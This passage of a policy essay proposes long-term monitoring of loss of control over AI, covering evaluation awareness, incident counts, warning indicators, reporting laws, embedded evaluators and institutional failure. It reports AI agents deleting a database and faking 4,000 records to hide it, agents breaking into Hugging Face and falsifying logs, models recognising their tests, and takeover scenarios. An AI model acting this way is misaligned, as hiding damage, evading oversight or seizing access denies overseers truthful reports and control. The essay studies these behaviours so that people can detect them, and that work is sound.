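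Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because a series of test results can look complete even when the tests no longer measure the same thing. The Singapore Consensus reports that Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness in a Claude 4.6 model that it thought its own tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. The Consensus recommends removing cues that reveal a test and watching for suspicious behaviour during testing.

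A long study can check every year whether tests reflect real use, which a single test cannot do. Researchers could match test tasks with similar ones from real use and compare how often agents break rules in each. If agents broke rules in one test task per thousand and in five real tasks per thousand, the tests would understate the real rate by four-fifths. The study should track this gap as an indicator in its own right. This would require access to private logs, but secure systems can let outsiders run an analysis without seeing a developer's model, and without the developer seeing exactly what they are looking for.

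Even good tests reveal only some of what a model might do, so its behaviour could be worse than the worst that testers find. When tests find little or no bad behaviour, the result should always come with a record of how hard the testers looked.

### When reports and definitions change

Counts of incidents depend on who reports them. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method behind the Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which searches for transcripts of AI misbehaviour that users have shared online. A statement by the centre, reproduced in SoylentNews' *Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds a 5x increase in scheming-related AI incidents*, says that credible incidents rose 4.9-fold over the first five months. Online discussion of scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Relative to discussion, incidents rose about 2.9-fold, which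 greater publicity does not easily explain.

This correction for publicity is sensible, but it doesn't account for growth in the number of agents. The centre notes that the increase coincided with a wave of more capable and more agentic models. Later figures have the same limitation. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) explains that the observatory relies on people posting on X, and that software developers posted most of this year's cases. If developers moved to another site, the count would fall quickly.

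The best remedy is a permanent sample of organisations, chosen at random, that report every incident along with how many hours their agents ran. Researchers can also estimate how many incidents nobody reports by comparing two independent sources. If one source finds A incidents, the other finds B, and C appear in both, the estimated total is

N = A × B / C

If one source lists 60 incidents, the other lists 50, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 150, although the two sources together list only 90. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if serious incidents are more likely to appear in both sources, so researchers should calculate it separately for minor and serious incidents.

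Definitions can drift even if reporting stays the same. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) warns that the lack of a common definition could make early warning shots hard to identify. A long study could keep a fixed set of 60 case descriptions and have each new group of coders classify them without seeing earlier verdicts. If coders classify 12 of them as losses of control in 2026 and 24 in 2046, the concept has become broader, and part of any rise in new cases may come from that change.

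It would also help to record plain facts before anyone labels a case: what people told the system to do, what it did, how long they took to stop it, and what damage it caused. Later researchers could then apply any definition to every case. The study should record rates per completed task as well as per hour, because an hour of agent use in 2046 may accomplish far more than one in 2026.

### Warnings that change what happens

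When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look wrong afterward. Before the year 2000, programmers warned that many computers would misread the date, and governments and companies spent enormous sums on repairs. Little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had been exaggerated. Some countries that had prepared much less also had few problems, which is some evidence of exaggeration.

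The Singapore Consensus notes that early action against a risk may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting the risk until it is too late. A long study cannot remove that dilemma, and its designers should not want people to ignore a warning for the sake of cleaner data. They can record every major response and its date, and ask forecasters how likely an event is with and without a proposed safeguard. Only the forecast whose condition occurs can be scored, but recording both helps later readers avoid mistaking a prevented event for a failed prediction.

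Comparing early and late adopters provides better evidence. Suppose some hospitals adopt AI diagnosis in 2027 and similar ones wait until 2032. In 2026, doctors in both groups diagnose 90% of test cases correctly without AI. By 2031 the figure is 80% in the early group and 87% in the late one. The early group has lost ten percentage points and the late group three, so the estimated effect of five years with AI is a loss of seven points. The same comparison works for safeguards, if some countries require shutdown drills years before others do.

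Early and late adopters of AI may differ in other ways. Hospitals that adopt early might already be short of skilled doctors, and late adopters can learn from the early ones' mistakes. Where practical, a government could make the groups more comparable by choosing by lottery which of its offices receive a system first. The comparison is possible only while some organisations have not adopted AI. Once all of them have, researchers can no longer collect a baseline, so the years just before adoption are the most valuable to measure.

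### Would a study lasting decades come too late?

A critic who accepts this design could still call the study pointless, because the danger may pass or become irreversible within a few years. If Christiano's figure of a roughly 10% chance of takeover in the next year applied to every year, the chance of reaching the study's fifth year without a takeover would be 59%, and the chance of reaching its twentieth would be 12%.

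Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede much of the practical point. They warn that by Level 4 dangerous systems may already be in wide use, that such systems act faster than people can respond, and that future capabilities may lead to a loss of control in a way nobody has foreseen. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers locked their systems down quickly after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. The critic's objection would be valid against a study that published nothing until 2036.

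The team should put most of its effort into the early years. Capability tests, shutdown drills and incident rates can provide useful data within the first year, and the team could spend half its money in the first five. If the danger comes early, this data is the only part of the study that could help. Otherwise, it will provide a baseline that nobody could reconstruct later. Early data cannot replace immediate safety work, and developers should not delay precautions until a trend is statistically significant.

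Some questions could take decades to answer even if AI does most of the world's work within five years and no takeover has happened. These include whether people keep the skill to run essential services, whether courts and voters can still overrule AI-run institutions, and whether a generation that has never worked without AI wants to.

After a takeover, the study would probably end, or continue in a form that nobody should trust, since the AI systems in power could control what it published. After a partial or temporary loss of control, however, researchers could measure how long recovery took, which powers people got back, and how those who had lost them lived in the meantime. These would be the first direct observations of steps 4 and 5. To interpret them, researchers would need to know what the same people could do and decide before the loss.

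## Institutions that could do the monitoring

No institution yet has everything needed to monitor loss of control over AI. A monitor would need access to what happens inside AI companies and the organisations that rely on AI, independence from the people it reports on, and money and records that outlast any one government or grant. It would also need the authority to issue warnings that require a response.

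AI companies have the best access but the least independence. AISI has skilled testers and public money, but it sees unreleased models only because developers let it. AI100 has an endowment and plans to report for a century, and the UN panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, but neither can demand a developer's records. Outsiders can still check published promises. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly assesses nine AI companies, recently warned that many developers were quietly abandoning safety commitments. But nobody outside OpenAI could have found the message board its agents were using in May.

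### Who would watch for warning signs?

The warning method that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted from Cold War intelligence starts with seven behaviours to watch for. The table lists them with the kind of evidence that might reveal each.

| Indicator | Meaning | Where it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Written reasoning that is missing, inconsistent or invented afterwards |
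| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems | Conversations in which the system adapts to how easily a person is swayed |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstating or omitting facts | Different answers in tests and in real use |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Old behaviour that returns after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting tools, permissions or data beyond set limits | Unexpected network connections and requests for permissions |
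| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal | Good results in training, harmful ones in new situations |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment after release | Changes to a model that nobody logged |

Developers and their customers hold almost all of this evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology has no right to see it, so Tkeshelashvili and colleagues relied on published experiments, reported incidents, interviews and four closed meetings in 2025. Evidence is likely to be scarcest where oversight is weakest. In one of their examples, an AI system that distributes humanitarian aid learns to deliver quickly by neglecting people who are hard to reach. In a country with few auditors, this could go unnoticed for a long time.

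Military and intelligence staff used the original method to trigger responses they had planned in advance, but the institute's warning levels have no such responses. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which body would declare a level or what anyone would then have to do, and they leave mitigation to later papers.

One of their models, the British system of terrorism threat levels, is run by a centre with staff from several agencies. The centre sets the level independently of ministers, and security managers adjust their precautions to match. AISI could do the same for AI, but it would need firmer rules for setting the level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in a single 2025 case, in which a coding agent deleted a company's database and then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage. They count three indicators in one case as one of the signs of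 Level 4, the second most serious level, even though the loss of one company's database is not a national emergency.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers the methods a monitor would use. For loss of control, it prioritises tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. It also calls for research on how to verify oversight that developers have handed to AI, because their own staff may struggle to understand that oversight. The contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, all writing as individuals, so experts from rival companies and countries can agree on much of what to study. The contributors add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

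### What developers have to report

Laws can give a monitor access to data that developers would rather keep private. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is meant to generate evidence for later policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026). Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

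Large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that they must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. In that report, they must disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

Incident reports would be more useful to a monitor, but they are mostly secret. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts lives at imminent risk, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The public can also report incidents. All these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary without names.

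California's definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York and Illinois use the same definition, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach met all these conditions.

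California reached a similar view. Mission Local reports that an official from the state's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Sixteen days later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had inserted fake entries in their records, which strengthens the case that the agents had deceived OpenAI. But somebody would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, and officials can't judge that without the details of an incident.

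At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. If the first yearly summary contains no incidents, readers will not know whether none occurred, the definition excluded those that did, or companies failed to report them.

California had considered stricter rules. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut models down. An earlier version of SB 53 also included yearly audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it.

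According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI has since asked for a stronger version of SB 53, a law it had opposed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, which was just as important a warning even though it had no outside victim. OpenAI did also call for better internal security.

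New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline than California's law, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, so they have to consider it before anyone is hurt.

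| Rules | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, and a yearly summary of incidents from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | Safety frameworks and yearly reports from a state office |
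| EU AI Act and code of practice | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Summaries of safety documents where needed to reduce risk |

These deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident. OpenAI took nine days, until 20 July, to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If both state laws had been in force and had covered the breach, New York would have received a report by 23 July and California by 4 August. New York's deadline is 12 days shorter than California's, and faster detection could have brought either report forward by up to nine days.

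None of these laws would produce much data on gradual disempowerment. Companies don't have to report that their staff have stopped overruling an AI system, nor do cities have to report that they can't run their benefits offices without one. National statistical offices could collect this information. They have surveyed firms for generations, keep individual answers confidential, and can legally compel replies to some surveys. The US Census Bureau already asks firms whether they use AI, and it could also ask how long they could operate without it.

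### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside an AI company with access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to bring them in, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since made very different arrangements.

Six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops, office space and tools much like those of the company's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports. It can still ask METR to remove certain information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

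Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. METR is so far the only one in the highest tier, and those in the lowest need permission to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators should be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. But Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they have other significant business with.

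OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements are useful but fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than METR had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks on its first assessment and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

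Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That is a serious gap, because in July the way staff responded to alarms mattered as much as the way the agents behaved. The agreements are also too short for long-term monitoring, since a four-month visit could supply only one measurement in a 20-year study.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to what a long study needs, because it assesses companies instead of single models and METR intends to repeat it periodically, whether or not anyone releases a new model. The report considers whether a company's internal agents have the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which they run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR could ask the same questions in 2036, when today's tests will be useless, if companies still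 agreed to take part.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November. The channel could be valuable if an AI system escaped across borders, or if one government mistook the system's actions for an attack by the other. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

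But a government can only pass on what it knows and is willing to admit. While OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, the US government could not have warned anyone, because even OpenAI did not know about the attack. A shared log of incidents, with agreed definitions, would help a long study more than emergency calls would. The American and Chinese contributors to the Singapore Consensus would be well placed to draft the definitions.

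### Programmes that have lasted

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. It began with 5,209 adults, who returned every two years for examinations, and later enrolled their children and grandchildren. In 1961 the researchers reported that high blood pressure and high cholesterol made heart disease more likely. They could show this because they had taken the measurements before people fell ill. An AI study could enrol a fixed group of hospitals, councils and firms, and measure how well each one works without AI before it becomes dependent.

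The Framingham study is a poor guide to the largest danger, permanent loss of control over AI, though. Hundreds of its participants developed heart disease, so researchers could compare them with those who did not. Humanity can permanently lose control only once, so researchers could not make a similar comparison. AI models also change every few months, and companies have more reason to hide failures than patients have to hide their blood pressure.

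Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, in 1958. Within a few years his record showed that the gas was building up in the atmosphere. Budget cuts interrupted the measurements for several months in 1964, and Keeling struggled for years to persuade funders that routine monitoring was worth paying for. The US government started its own series on the same mountain in 1974, so the record no longer depended on one scientist's grants. Even so, a White House budget proposal in 2025 would have closed the observatory.

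Control over AI is harder to monitor than atmospheric carbon dioxide, because no single number measures it and most of the data are inside private companies. Keeling needed patience and money to track carbon dioxide, but he could sample the air without anyone's permission. Carbon dioxide also has a standard unit and mixes so well through the atmosphere that scientists on another continent can check the trend.

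The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, shows how a panel can let readers see its judgement change. In its main reports, it has stated with steadily greater certainty that people are warming the planet.

| Report | Judgement |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be largely natural |
| 1995 | The evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most recent warming (at least a 66% chance) |
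| 2007 | They "very likely" did (over 90%) |
| 2013 | Human influence is "extremely likely" to be the main cause (at least 95%) |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that people have warmed the planet |

Because the IPCC attached numbers to words such as "likely", readers can see that its doubt about the main cause of recent warming fell from as much as a third in 2001 to 5% or less in 2013. Readers can't track changes in confidence this way across the three AI100 reports. An AI panel could start attaching numbers to such words at its next meeting, with almost no effort.

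The evidence behind the numbers would be harder to copy. The IPCC makes no measurements of its own but reviews thousands of studies, many of which use public records like Keeling's. An AI panel would depend on whatever companies chose to release. The IPCC's main reports have come out five to eight years apart, and governments approve each summary line by line. An AI panel that worked this way might still be negotiating the wording when the next generation of models arrived. Greater certainty also did not bring enough action on its own. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2021.

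### How a monitor could fail

Long programmes often lose funding because another year of the same measurements looks less exciting than a new project. The Framingham Heart Study almost closed around 1970, when its government funders decided it had done its job, and private donations kept it going. An endowment would be safer than yearly grants. A monitor that costs $20 million a year would need a $500 million endowment if it spent 4% of it annually. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, so the industry could easily afford it.

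Developers could also gain influence over monitoring institutions by funding them. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Governments could reduce this influence by charging developers a compulsory fee and letting an independent board spend it, so that no company could punish a bad report by withdrawing its funding.

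Careers are a subtler source of influence. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has moved to Anthropic, another has moved to California's emergency office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and the state gains from hiring people who understand its law. But evaluators may hesitate to criticise a company they hope to join, so a monitor should offer long contracts and require a waiting period before senior staff can work for a developer.

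**Withheld data.** A company can cooperate with investigators but still keep them from examining the most awkward questions. Mission Local notes that OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood inquiry to 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

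A monitor with legal powers to demand documents and interview staff would depend much less on a company's goodwill, and Arnold and Llerena want governments to have such powers. If a monitor lacked them, it could at least publish a list of every request the company refused.

Even a well-informed warning may reach people with no duty to act on it. Arnold and Llerena fear that incident reports will sit in a state agency with limited authority. US aviation has a partial remedy for this problem. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't order changes. When it sends the transport secretary a recommendation, though, the secretary must reply formally within 90 days and give reasons for any rejection. A body monitoring AI could have the same right to a reply, with a much shorter deadline, perhaps 72 hours for an agent that was still running.

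A monitoring institution may also come to depend on AI, as Wijk and colleagues did when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack in which that model had taken part. People could still check a random sample of the transcripts the AI clears. If one in every 1,000 cleared transcripts contained serious misconduct, reading 3,000 would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one case. One person spending ten minutes on each would need about three months. The institution should also use models from several developers, although they may miss the same things if they learned from similar data.

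The worst failure would be for the people or systems the monitor was supposed to warn about to suppress its findings. The Soviet census of 1937 counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than Stalin expected, largely because of famine. The government cancelled the results, arrested the officials responsible and had several of them shot. A new census two years later gave a higher total, which the government accepted.

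Measurements that a regime doesn't control can expose this kind of falsification. From 2007, Argentina's government published inflation figures that few economists believed, and it fined some of those who published their own. Alberto Cavallo, an economist then at MIT, collected prices from supermarket websites. In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), he found inflation of about 20% a year, while the official figure was about 8%. Similarly, teams in several rival countries could each repeat the main measurements of an AI study.

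Even that would not help after a worldwide takeover, because no country would be out of reach. In a gradual disempowerment, monitoring might end much less noticeably. For example, an agency run largely by AI could decide that surveys of human control were no longer worth the money, and there might be nobody left with both the interest and the authority to overrule it.
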